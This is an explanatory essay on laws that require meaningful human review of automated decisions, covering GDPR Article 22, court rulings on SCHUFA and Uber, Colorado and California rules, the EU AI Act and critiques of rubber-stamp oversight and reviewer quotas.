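Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and normally has to offer human intervention afterwards. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the restriction by involving a member of staff, even if that person only clicks once.

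European regulators said in joint guidance in 2018 that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. An employer with a 99% acceptance target would be creating evidence of the first of these conditions, routine agreement.

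The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention warns that time pressure can undermine a reviewer's judgement. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper treats oversight as depending on how the organisation works as well as on who does the reviewing. Both documents are guidance, so a court could interpret the law more narrowly.

Courts have so far been willing to examine how much human reviewers actually contribute to a decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender that requires its staff to follow the score 95% of the time would struggle to deny doing so. Earlier that year, a Dutch appeal court ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had removed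 from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was not much more than symbolic.

### Laws that order a person to review

Colorado also gives people a right to human review after an unfavourable decision, where this is "commercially reasonable". The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have barred upper management from steering these reviewers' decisions and required employers to shield them from retaliation. An adherence target is plainly steering by management, so this wording would have ruled one out for these reviewers. In October, Crenshaw still complained that the review rules went further than the act, which requires a trained reviewer with the power to override.

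Even the August draft would have allowed some very quick reviews. In one of its examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. This is sensible if the decision depends only on the score.

The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, but Reviewer B, who overrides at random, would produce many full reversals. More importantly, this right helps only people who ask for a review. The reviewers who handle everyone else's cases don't get the same protection, even though they are the most likely to have quotas.

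#### Corroborating a dismissal in California

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. An employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds misleading.

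A reviewer may be able to do this in seconds, depending on what counts as corroboration. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner sat idle for 90 minutes. The scanner log would show the same 90 minutes, so the reviewer would have to talk to the worker or her supervisor to learn that the scanner was broken. An earlier version of the bill required "an independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. But CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers, reads the version that legislators passed as letting the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other relevant information. On that reading, checking the scanner log might be enough.

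The penalties are small, at up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue. If a proper check costs $100 in staff time, skipping it loses money on average only when the chance of a $500 fine is above 20%.

SB 947 could also protect reviewers. Its definition of an automated system includes data analytics that produce a score, which might well cover a dashboard that rates reviewers on speed and agreement. If an employer relied primarily on that score to dismiss a reviewer, someone would have to corroborate it, and the reviewer could ask for a description of the data. This wouldn't make the target itself unlawful. It is easy to corroborate that a reviewer accepted 88% of recommendations against a target of 95%, and nothing in the summaries of the law requires the employer to justify the target.

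#### Physicians and insurance denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter about what the reviewer has to read. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, and only after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances.

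A doctor who refused 50 claims in 10 seconds on those grounds, as the former Cigna employee described, could not have done this. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time or maximum number of cases, and a signed denial looks the same whether or not the doctor opened the file. Even in California, the law wouldn't have helped most of naviHealth's patients, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

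#### Oversight by design in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns how developers build "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and managing workers. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. This includes being able to interpret, disregard or reverse the output, and to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

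A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but that isn't in the text. The act also doesn't generally require anyone to check each recommendation. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but both could have the same quota and click "accept".

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Those covering the management of workers will now start in December 2027 (Pannini and Benassi, 2026, *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*). Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will start in August 2028.

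### Do these duties legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that they wrongly assume people can do the checking expected of them. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who signs off on its output, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

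He proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Much of the evidence on reviewers fits Green's first claim. Anthropic's testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands even though they had no target. But the Allegheny screeners resisted many wrong scores when they had information the tool lacked. Green's claim is therefore too strong for some jobs, though a legislator can't tell in advance which ones.

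The argument for these duties is that they let outsiders question how an organisation treats its reviewers. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the plaintiffs gained access to the company's records on performance, pay and discipline because it had promised that clinical staff would decide. The Uber drivers used Article 22 in a similar way. Without a rule or promise that a person will decide, an employer could call its quotas a private matter.

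Pannini and Benassi offer some evidence that workers value human review. They interviewed union representatives from eight British call centres, where software rates the sentiment of employees' conversations with customers. The resulting scores can affect variable pay by up to 40%. Feelings towards the software were less negative where employees could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. But Green could cite the same finding to support his argument, since human review made the system more acceptable and the interviews don't show whether it made the scores more accurate.

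Which side is right about a particular law depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Under SB 947, the Labor Commissioner has to show that a reviewer's signature was worthless, so the signature protects the employer, as Green would predict. Under Colorado's law, the employer must show that its reviewer had time and other information or lose the exemption, which gives it a reason to keep its quotas reasonable.

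Colorado's test still doesn't fully address Green's objection, because time, authority and expertise don't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were experienced and free to disagree with the AI, but they put in less effort when it was better. A law that fully addressed the objection would also require data on the share of errors that reviewers catch.

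### What records would prove a real review?

Staney says of his 20 years in recruiting, "We tracked how fast. We never tracked how." Colorado's August draft would have required organisations to record more than speed whenever someone requested a review. The record would have included the reviewer's identity, training and authority, the times of the review, the evidence available, the outcome and a written justification.

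Reviewers may not open the evidence available to them. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asked for records of what reviewers considered. A log of the documents they opened would come closer to showing this, but it is easy to game. Written justifications are also weak evidence, because software can now draft a plausible one in seconds. Colorado's ban on using AI to assist these reviews should help if it can be enforced.

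The timestamps of a single case also reveal little. The log for the whole day would show whether cases overlapped and whether the reviewer had time to check them all. In the earlier example, a log of 200 cases in 400 minutes would prove that the reviewer did not check every case carefully.

None of the items on Colorado's list would reveal a target. An investigator would also need the quotas and adherence goals in force at the time, the bonus formula, and any warnings to staff who missed their targets. These documents are harder to fake than a justification because managers write them to run the business rather than to satisfy a regulator. To show that the reviews worked, an organisation would need catch rates and false override rates from seeded errors or blind second reviews.

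Detailed logs of reviewers' work are a form of surveillance, and a manager who has them may turn them into a new speed target. An organisation could reduce this risk by letting auditors see individual logs and giving managers only team totals.

The other risk is that an organisation that tests its reviewers may create evidence against itself. If it finds a catch rate of 14%, anyone who sues it can use that result, while a competitor that never tested has produced no such evidence. A law that punishes only proven failures therefore gives organisations a reason not to test. Colorado's presumption partly corrects this, since an employer with no records has no evidence to rebut it. The correction would be stronger if that evidence had to include a catch rate.
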